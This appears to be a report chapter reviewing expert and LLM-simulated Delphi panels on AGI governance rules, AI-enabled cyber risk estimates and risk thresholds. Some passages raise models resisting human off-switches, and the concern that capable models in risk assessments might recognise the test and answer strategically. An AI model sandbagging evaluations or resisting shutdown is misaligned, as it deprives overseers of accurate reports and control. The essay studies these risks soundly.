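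The survey was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), was addressed to AGI experts, politicians, international lawyers, ethicists and futurists. The published list of participants includes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, someone from the United Nations System Staff College, consultants, two science fiction writers and at least six people affiliated with the Millennium Project, including its head, Jerome Glenn, and the Delphi pioneer Theodore Gordon. At least four people, including Russell, were also on the list of 55, so they were rating rules drawn partly from their own views.

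The panel was less concentrated in rich countries than that of the 272-expert study. About 60% of its members came from Europe or North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and only 3% from Africa.

Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 answered at least one question, and between 179 and 190 rated each governance model. The organisers asked people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with and described the first sets as more technical, so different people may have rated different items. They give no number of raters for any of the 41 rules. They report 2,109 answers in all, including comments, and the five models account for 920 of these. If each rating of a rule counted as one answer, each rule had at most 29 raters on average. If one person's ratings of a whole set of rules counted as one answer, each of the six sets could have had up to 198 raters on average. The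 second reading fits better with the numbers for the models, but the organisers should have said how they counted.

Later accounts use the larger figure. The Millennium Project reports on its web page *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* that 335 people from 65 countries assessed the rules, and its *Future AI* (2026), the latest edition, repeats both numbers. The publisher of Glenn's 2025 book, which has the same title as the web page, describes the panel as coming from 47 countries. About a third of the 335 looked at the questionnaire but rated nothing.

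### The 41 rules

Panellists scored each rule up to 10, and the organisers reported the share who gave it a 9 or a 10. These are some of the results, from the highest to the lowest:

| Proposed rule | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
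| Humans and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Developers prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised third parties carry out unscheduled inspections | 47% |
| Countries have national licensing procedures for AGI | 39% |
| Authorities can intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Users keep a log of AGI use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
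| Software inside the AGI allows continuous auditing in real time | 29% |
| A UN agency learns from the checks in treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 28% |

For 21 of the 41 rules, more than half of the raters gave a score of 9 or 10. The most popular rules mostly describe how an AGI must behave, and the least popular include many of the ways to check that it does. One panellist admitted to scoring a set of rules about the AI itself more generously because they were clear and seemed more realistic than the other proposals.

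Small differences between the scores mean little. A rule that an AGI's output must be labelled as AGI output got 60%, although it is almost the same as the rule about self-identification, which got 74%. The rules also overlap and sometimes conflict. Four of the nine highest-rated rules concern switching an AGI off. One requires that an AGI can shut down automatically when it breaks a rule, and another requires that it cannot turn its own power on or off. One panellist warned that a sudden shutdown could kill people if hospitals relied on the system, and another suggested turning off separate modules instead.

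### The five governance models

For the models, panellists judged effectiveness on a five-point scale from very low to very high. These percentages come from the published counts of raters:

| Model | Raters | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies, academics and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 179 | 50% | 20% |
| UN agency for AGI, with some tasks given to other international bodies | 184 | 46% | 24% |
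| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 45% | 25% |
| Most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 180 | 42% | 36% |
| UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 26% |

No model had clear majority support, and a central UN agency did about as well as a system without an owner. The proposal to gather the chips in a few supervised centres, which the slides credit to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, divided people most. The slides also list a model based on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization. The organisers thought it was easy to understand but probably too static, and they left it off the questionnaire. In their comments, several panellists then proposed arrangements like those for nuclear weapons, aviation or medicines.

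The report's summary states that most of the panel agreed that AGI governance must be both global and national, with many kinds of participant, but no rating measured this. The questions on four of the six sets of rules assumed a UN agency, so panellists who opposed UN involvement could say so only in comments, as some did. Ojanen's panel strongly favoured global governance in general, but when it rated five forums for cooperation, it gave the UN the lowest score, 2.79 out of 5.

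The organisers then turned the rules into a list of recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users. They left out the percentages, so an official who reads only this summary cannot tell that the first recommendation to the UN, to learn from the weapons treaties, had the lowest score of all 41 rules. The Millennium Project reports that, because of the study, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The Millennium Project (2026) republished the whole study in August 2026, describing it as the most extensive overview of expert judgements on the subject to date, although the ratings date from 2023.

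### High ratings without costs

Giving one rule 10 out of 10 doesn't stop a panellist from giving the next 40 the same score. If they do, the organisers can't tell which of those rules the panellist would drop first. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, a Delphi study on heart care in Quebec, notes that ratings separate items of similar importance poorly and that studies using them often keep a great many items.

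Some of the Millennium Project's panellists also factored practical considerations into their scores. One gave UN software inside every AGI a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. A panellist also gave a 7 to the ability to distinguish how people act from how they should act, doubting that it was realistic but wanting the world to strive for it. A rule on early signs of superintelligence got a 10 mainly because a high score would make discussion of it more likely. A 7 can therefore mean an excellent idea that the panellist expects to fail or a fair one they expect to work. Ojanen's two scales avoid this confusion because panellists can separately rate how likely and how desirable a policy is. But neither scale measures cost, and probability can't stand in for it, because a cheap policy can be as improbable as an expensive one.

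Suppose a new agency has 50 staff. Inspecting developers would take 40 of them, auditing training data 45, and checking that AI systems identify themselves as AI only two. The Millennium Project's panel gave these rules 47%, 49% and 74%, respectively. The agency has enough staff to enforce the last rule and one of the other two. The two-point difference between those two is too small to settle the choice. The agency would also need to know how much harm each measure prevents, and the Millennium Project did not ask its panel about that.

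Rating rules one at a time also hides how they depend on each other. All four rules about switches got high scores, although once an AGI has a reliable off-switch, the other three add much less than the first. In other cases one rule needs another. Proof of safety before licensing got top marks from 57% of raters, but licensing itself got them from 39%. If the same people rated both, at least 18% of them gave top marks to the condition but not to the system that would impose it.

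Ranking forces a choice, but it also has problems. In the first round of the European study, 21 people ranked five aspects of AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5. Random rankings would have given each aspect a total of about 63. The totals ran from 59, for transparency and fairness, to 66, for citizen participation, so there was little agreement on the order of priorities. Respondents complained that the ranking questions were difficult and that they considered many options equal, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped the format. They also discarded a rating question because some people had answered it as a ranking.

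Asking for a short list worked better. When members of the same panel each chose up to three gaps in the EU's approach, 55% picked the concentration of power in a few American companies and 9% picked the environmental footprint of AI. The result shows policymakers what the panel would put first, but not what it would give up in return. Organisers could get a better idea of that by publishing a rough cost for each rule and giving every panellist a fixed budget, so that supporting inspections would leave less for other rules.

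The European Policy Delphi can show an official when a proposal's supporters doubt it will happen, and the comments explain some of those doubts. But each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and almost none of them came from the companies that would have to comply. The Millennium Project's comments would help someone drafting a treaty to anticipate objections, for example that user logs threaten privacy, that access to an AGI's code would put off some countries, and that the UN has no power to seize chips. Its scores can show that a rule requiring AI to identify itself would meet little resistance from people like these panellists, but not whether a regulator should spend its first year on that rule.

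## Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates: expert and simulated panels

The 272-expert study asked panellists how likely each kind of catastrophe was. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead described one way in which criminals could use AI to do harm, split it into steps, and asked experts how much a model with a given ability would help at each step. They measured ability by the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Benchmark scores are easy to collect, but they measure only what a model can do in a test, not how much damage would follow. If experts can link scores to damage once, anyone can look up an estimate for the next model from its score, without reconvening the panel.

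### The question and the procedure

For hacking, the researchers relied heavily on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking contests. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, from a few minutes to about a day, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The experts take one puzzle at a time and suppose it is the hardest one a model can solve. They then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count a puzzle as solvable if the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. They encourage experts to think about what else such a model could probably do, since the puzzle itself may be of little use to a criminal.

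The panels follow the IDEA protocol. Each expert privately gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a confidence level, then discusses them with the others and estimates again without having to agree. In the full version, superforecasters lead the discussion and question the experts' reasons.

The experts start from a baseline, an estimate of how well the criminals would do without AI. For the later risk models, the researchers built the baselines from past incidents and had a specialist review each one. To test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors, and smaller errors would be harder to spot.

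### The March 2025 pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on one step of one scenario. In that scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

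The researchers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, nine came to the two-hour online workshop and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then discarded answers from two panellists who had misunderstood the question. The published estimates come from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and five for the other three.

The panel worked in two groups, A and B, so that everyone would have a chance to speak. Each puzzle took fifteen minutes: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. Panellists gave a single probability each time, without the range that the full protocol requires. These are the group averages, worked out from the individual estimates:

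| Fastest human team's time | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But nobody on the panel gave an estimate near the middle of the second range. For the hardest puzzle, the five final estimates were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. They average 58% because three of the five panelists were in group A, which gave the higher estimates. With two from group A and three from group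 B, the average would have been about 51%.

Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than puzzles, and that few people know how to get the most out of a language model. Both arguments are reasonable, and testing models on more puzzles would not settle the disagreement. A better test would be an uplift study, which gives some people access to a model, withholds it from others, and compares how they do on realistic tasks.

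Discussion changed 19 of the 29 published estimates, but only seven by five points or more. The largest change was on the easiest puzzle, where one panellist in group B went from 75% to 30%. Estimates converged within groups but not between them. On the fourth puzzle, one member of group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55%, and the gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 points.

The discussions also affected later first estimates, so those estimates were not independent. Before the last discussion, a panellist in group B wrote that the earlier ones had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The groups may still have differed from the start, since chance could easily have put the more worried experts in the same group. With so few people, the data can't show whether the discussions or these initial differences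 explain the gap between the groups. A single group of seven might have agreed on one of these arguments, with no sign that another set of experts would choose the other.

The design probably added some error too. Several panellists felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. That order was doubtful, since a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. One panellist gave the third puzzle a lower estimate than the second for this reason. Panellists also asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had, and some made different assumptions about this without saying so.

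### Fifty estimates from each expert

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach to nine complete scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of groups that carry out a type of attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success. The result is an expected loss in dollars per year, which a regulator or company could in principle compare with a risk threshold.

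Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The model had ten quantities to estimate, each at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, so an expert who completed both rounds would write down 400 numbers. The researchers had already reduced the work by leaving out any step that criminals complete at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI could add little there. A panel still needs up to a month of part-time work for one model.

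The panellists' estimates varied much less for probabilities than for quantities, such as the number of criminal groups. For quantities, the spread grew with the difficulty of the puzzle. The wider spread may reflect real uncertainty about what a very capable model would change, but it also arises because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while quantities have no fixed upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether panellists gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, since someone who disagrees with eight other specialists has some reason to be less sure. The correlation between width and distance, computed for each expert, ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so the tendency was strong for some experts and almost absent for others. This does not show who was right, because the whole group may have been wrong.

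Some answers suggested inattention or confusion. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another expert gave the same figure for all five puzzles when estimating one quantity, which may reflect fatigue or a considered view that AI makes no further difference.

### From four numbers to a yearly loss

The organisers turn each expert's four numbers into a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. They treat the best guess as the mode (the most likely value) rather than the median or mean, because earlier research suggests that people asked for a best guess tend to report the mode. They then adjust the curve until the share of its area between the expert's lowest and highest values matches the expert's stated confidence, such as 70%.

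For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, which has a lower end *a*, a mode *m*, an upper end *b* and a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 criminal groups and the fitted curve runs from 10 to 110. The mean is (10 + 120 + 110)/6 = 40, well above the best guess, because the expert thought the number could be much higher than 30 but only slightly lower. Multiplying the experts' best guesses together would ignore this asymmetry.

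A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats the process many times. This produces a distribution of possible losses that reflects the experts' disagreement.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time matters because worried experts tend to give high figures throughout. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups making 100 attempts each and another expects 50 groups making 500 each. Their totals are 1,000 and 25,000 attempts, which average 13,000. Mixing their answers at random would lower the average to 30 × 300 = 9,000, and half of the results would combine one expert's number of groups with the other's number of attempts per group, a combination neither expert believes.

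The arithmetic does not improve the inputs, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. The curves show how unsure each expert is about an average, but not how much losses would vary from year to year, so they probably understate the chance of an exceptionally bad year.

### Whether the benchmark improves the estimate

An expert who is shown a benchmark puzzle has to guess what else the model can do before guessing what criminals would do with it. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the project, a reader suggested skipping the first guess by describing a new model in detail and asking cybersecurity experts for the median annual risk. The reader expected this to give better estimates. Jakub Krys, who worked on the project's cyber models, replied that some experts had indeed found a puzzle irrelevant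 to the step they had to estimate, and that the team was adding other evidence, such as more realistic tests and incident records.

Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same panel. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a question too finely has a drawback. An expert asked whether a group will get into a network can draw on general experience of how often it happens, whereas a list of separate steps will leave out some routes, and each expert may imagine a different route. But splitting shows where experts disagree. In the pilot, they disagreed about whether contest puzzles resemble real work, which a single figure for annual risk would have hidden.

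Linking a risk estimate to a test result also protects it against bad forecasts of AI progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% assuming AI models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

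The participants were therefore badly wrong about the date, but their estimate of the risk given the ability did not depend on it. The higher figure does not automatically apply, because it was conditional on several abilities together. Their error also casts some doubt on the 1.5% figure, since people who underestimate what AI models can do may also misjudge how much the models would help an attacker.

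Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Cybench scores rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Once models solve every puzzle, the mapping gives them all the same risk estimate, even if later models are more capable.

### Language models as panellists

If all nine cyber models were the size of the ransomware one, each expert would have to make 450 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, imitate five experts. They gave each copy a description of a person with a particular security background and told it to work out what skills the puzzle needs, set out a plausible range, check for overconfidence and then give an estimate. A second round made no significant difference in early trials, so they dropped it, which made this a single-round survey without feedback or revision rather than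 a Delphi study.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, simulated the whole procedure. Five copies of a language model, each with its own description, receive the same evidence and give an estimate with a reason. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without attribution. The five then see the summary and revise or confirm their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise this way in about eleven minutes, at a cost of $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

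Nobody can observe the true chance that a given type of attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz set tests that any reliable estimator would have to pass. In the main test, they took published results of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the others. They compared the experts' error with that of guessing the average of the other results.

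| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation, average error | Opus 4.1: correlation, average error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 points | 0.95, 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 points | 0.98, 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 points | 0.93, 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

The errors are small, and memory probably does not explain them. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without other information, the errors were 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1. The estimates also changed with the evidence provided. Their correlation with the true scores on Cybench and CyberGym was negative when the researchers replaced the names of the AI systems and benchmarks with neutral labels, and rose above 0.9 when they restored the names and descriptions.

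The correlations partly reflect how easy the question was. Two of the three types of task on BountyBench are much easier for AI systems than the third, and guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. The test also used a single round, so it can't show whether the feedback that makes the procedure a Delphi study improves accuracy. Above all, it only involved predicting one AI system's score on a benchmark where similar systems had known scores. The risk models need estimates of what criminals would do with a system that may not exist yet, and accurate score predictions are only indirect evidence that those estimates would be accurate.

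Even on these easier questions, the simulated experts judged their own uncertainty poorly. Each gave a plausible range with every estimate, but the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as calibrated intervals. The method used for the cyber models nonetheless requires such ranges, because it turns them directly into curves.

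### Simulated panels against human ones

Simulated panels are closest to human ones on probabilities. In the ransomware model, probability estimates from Murray and colleagues' simulated experts differed from the human ones by 6% on average and at most 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When two quantities that are each 70% lower are multiplied, the product is only 9% of the human figure, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk from AI could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

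The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder puzzle, which is inconsistent if a model that solves the harder puzzle can also solve the easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the official ranking of the puzzles may be wrong, and that the human experts, who saw all five descriptions at once, may have raised their estimates from one puzzle to the next simply because the list was in order of difficulty.

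Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels also matched the human medians well on the probabilities in the ransomware model, but not on counts. These are the second-round medians for a model that can solve the hardest puzzle:

| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

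Multiplying each panel's medians together gives 157,500 attempts a year for Opus 4.1, 12,000 for the human experts and 8,370 for GPT-5.1. Murray and colleagues' Claude panel gave lower estimates than human experts, but Lorenz and Fritz's panel of Opus, also a Claude model, gave much higher ones. It is therefore not safe to correct the figures by assuming that language models underestimate the risk.

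The pilot shows even more clearly how little agreement with human experts can prove. Lorenz and Fritz gave their simulated panels the same five puzzles. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points on average, while Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points and were generally higher. In Murray and colleagues' earlier experiments, by contrast, the simulated estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Groups A and B differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, so a simulated panel can closely match one human group while contradicting the other, and the match doesn't show which group was right.

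Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the simulated medians were about 65 mm and the human median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. As in the ransomware model, the panels diverged when they had to extrapolate furthest from known data.

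This exercise also shows that simulated panels are easier to update than human ones. When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after the original study and reran the panel, the GPT-5.1 medians fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening 22 human specialists to consider a few years of new data would be slow and expensive, and they would remember their earlier answers. But the accuracy of an update depends on the estimate it starts from, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

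### Whether copies of one model are separate experts

Averaging several opinions improves an estimate only if their errors differ enough to cancel out. Human experts have read different things, held different jobs and seen different attacks. Copies of a language model share the same training and differ only in the personas in their prompts and in random variation in their outputs.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the descriptions affect the estimates. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, different simulated experts running on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same expert running on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. In a separate test on the pilot's puzzles, they replaced the five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters",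 and the panel's average estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Writing richer biographies therefore seems unlikely to make a panel much more diverse.

A simulated panel's narrow final spread is therefore weak evidence that its answer is correct. In the first round, the Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 panels' average estimates of the number of criminal groups already differed by more than a factor of six. Each panel's members shared an assumption about how many new criminals a very capable model would attract, and discussion within the panel could not have revealed it. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from the disagreement between language models.

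Different models can make the same mistake, however. One question in the ransomware exercise concerned the average ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but it could also be read as the average across all victims, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Four of the five simulated experts started from the lower figure on GPT-5.1, as did four of five on Opus 4.1. The human experts all worked from the higher one.

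The feedback then made the Opus panel worse. One simulated expert had read the question as intended and estimated $575,000 for the easiest puzzle. The mediator reported an average of $254,000 and said that one estimate was notably higher. In the second round, the expert lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier and should moderate. The lone correct expert on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and pointed out that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

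Dalkey's experiments raised the same danger for human panels, that a correct minority would move towards a mistaken majority. Here the researchers could follow the shift step by step because they had the models' written reasoning as well as their answers. When they reworded the question and ran it again, every estimate for the easiest puzzle came within 6% of $550,000. But they knew where to look because they had human answers to compare with. On a question that no human panel has answered, agreement among four out of five simulated experts would look like a good result even if they had all misread the question.

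The pilot's two groups showed that human panels aren't fully independent either. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure, spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds in the human ransomware panel, from 0.49 to 0.19 in the Opus 4.1 panel and from 0.10 to 0.08 in the GPT-5.1 panel. The human experts disagreed more than either simulated panel in both rounds.

### Doubts and hopes among risk modellers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants worried that simulated experts are new and that there is too little evidence they work, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether they could stand in for people. Specialists who understand both a field such as virology and how AI models behave are rare, and their time is expensive. Participants thought superforecasters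 might fill part of the gap, though it is unclear whether general forecasting skill is enough for such technical questions. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI and helped to build the cyber models, which helps explain their interest in the method, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

They call one of these "epistemic circularity", meaning that researchers would be using AI systems to judge the dangers of similarly built AI systems. In the cyber models, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the simulated estimates, and its own Cybench score set the level that the researchers treated as the current state of the art. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers, perhaps strategically. There is no evidence that this happened in the cyber models. A simpler explanation for the low estimates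 is that the simulated experts, in giving their reasons, often doubted that contest puzzles are a good guide to real attacks. But a human reader could not easily tell whether such doubts were honest or a pretext for a low estimate.

Checking the estimates against real events would help most, but the catastrophes they concern have not happened, and records of ordinary cyberattacks seldom show whether AI played a part. Agreement with human experts is a poor substitute because groups of experts disagree with each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest that expert panels are partly making up for tests that measure the wrong thing. If so, better tests would improve both human and simulated estimates, and replacing human panelists with simulated ones would not fix that problem.

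Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than an equally accurate human one, because expert judgement carries more authority than software. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining the two, with people checking the language models' estimates. In the cyber models, one expert reviewed every simulated value for plausibility. This is a light check, because a reviewer who sees a plausible number first may not notice that an independent estimate would have been three times higher. The comparisons so far suggest that it would be better for language models to estimate the probabilities and for human experts to spend their limited time on the counts, where the two language models differed by a factor of six.

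## Attempts to agree on risk thresholds for advanced AI

To decide whether a company may release its next AI model, a regulator needs both an estimate of the risk, such as yearly losses from AI-assisted ransomware, and a risk threshold, the level at which a rule requires someone to act or stop. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they would do the same. Researchers have since asked experts how to set these thresholds. The experts largely agree on who should set them and what qualities they should have, but agree much less on what would justify a particular threshold.

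### Risk, capability and computing power

A rule can state a threshold in at least three ways. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. US dam agencies, for example, start from a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the failure of a dam. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A compute threshold sets an amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a US executive order, since rescinded, imposed requirements on companies training models with more than 10²⁶.

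Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reserve the term "risk threshold" for the first type. They define a capability threshold as a capability together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it, so a company that adds those safeguards may proceed. A "red line" is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For example, Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024 that no AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. The terms are not settled, and OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for levels that others call capability thresholds.

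Computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the furthest removed from harm. Developers can test a capability only once a model exists, and a capability is still only a proxy for risk. A limit on risk addresses harm directly but requires estimates like those in the cyber models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that for rare or novel catastrophes, such estimates may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

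Companies have mostly set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had roughly committed to pausing if a model crossed a capability threshold and they could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic later dropped its pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

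### The Oxford survey

Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy group, surveyed experts in September and October 2024. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of these 379 (44%) took part. Respondents came in similar numbers from universities, government, companies and civil society, and almost a third lived in the United States. People could skip any question, and the number of answers fell from about 160 for the first statements to about 113 for the last. The flow chart lists 116 people who finished and 55 who did not, a total of 171 rather than 166.

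Each respondent rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could give reasons for their ratings. Schuett and colleagues describe no step in which respondents saw one another's answers or revised their own, so this was a single-round survey rather than a Delphi study.

These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded a threshold | 1.56 |
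| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on expert opinions about acceptable risk | 0.63 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on those in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
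| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving | −0.02 |

The statement about using compute alone was somewhat leading, because it began with the claim that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. But a separate public consultation supports the result. Schuett and colleagues posted open questions on an OECD website, and 26 of the 45 participants wrote that compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold. Only three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves.

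Respondents agreed much less about what compute thresholds are good for. The statement that some thresholds should be defined in terms of compute had the widest spread of responses among the 98 statements. The average response on using compute to identify systems for closer scrutiny was −0.17 in the private sector and 0.79 elsewhere. The private-sector average may come from only 12 people, since all five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues publish are multiples of one-twelfth.

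### Why the survey could not produce a number

The three most popular ways to justify a risk threshold scored almost the same, a little over halfway from neutral to "somewhat agree". Respondents could support all three, but the methods could give very different limits. Copying the dam agencies would cap the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year. A cost-benefit analysis could allow far more risk if it assumed that AI would cure major diseases, and the limit from a survey of experts would depend on which experts answered.

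Respondents agreed that some level of risk is unacceptable, but on average were neutral about whether thresholds should be part of strict rules, such as a ban on deploying systems that exceed them. They favoured examining such systems further before deployment (1.49). Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutral result mainly to unreliable risk estimates, which respondents agreed make thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.23). However, the survey statement about strict rules gave unreliable estimates as the reason to avoid them, so respondents who opposed strict rules for another reason had no clear way to say so.

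Some of the apparent uncertainty probably comes from the wording. Respondents supported a threshold for unacceptable risk (1.25) and another below which risk is broadly acceptable (0.91), but they were neutral (0.02) on a statement proposing "two tiers" for these same kinds of risk. Some may have wanted more than two tiers, which scored 0.50, and others may not have noticed that the proposals were nearly the same. "Future-proof" could mean that a threshold survives technological change or that it is updated often. The questionnaire specified the second meaning, but Schuett and colleagues still suspect that respondents read the term in different ways. A second round could have shown respondents these contradictions and asked them to explain.

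Schuett and colleagues also set no rule for what counts as consensus. They describe a mean of 0.54 as agreement and a mean of 0.48 as neither agreement nor disagreement, but the difference is too small to justify that distinction.

No statement proposed a particular probability of harm or amount of compute for respondents to accept or reject. One statement said that risk thresholds should be based on surveys of the level of risk that a diverse set of experts considers acceptable. Respondents mildly supported such surveys, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask them what level they would accept or whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which some participants questioned in their comments. Agreement on the qualities of a good threshold, such as being verifiable or enforceable, therefore overstates support for having one.

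### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley used discussion instead of ratings. They held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 and published a first draft the same month. They revised it in response to an online workshop on 16 December and comments by email, and the revision is dated February 2025. Participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government.

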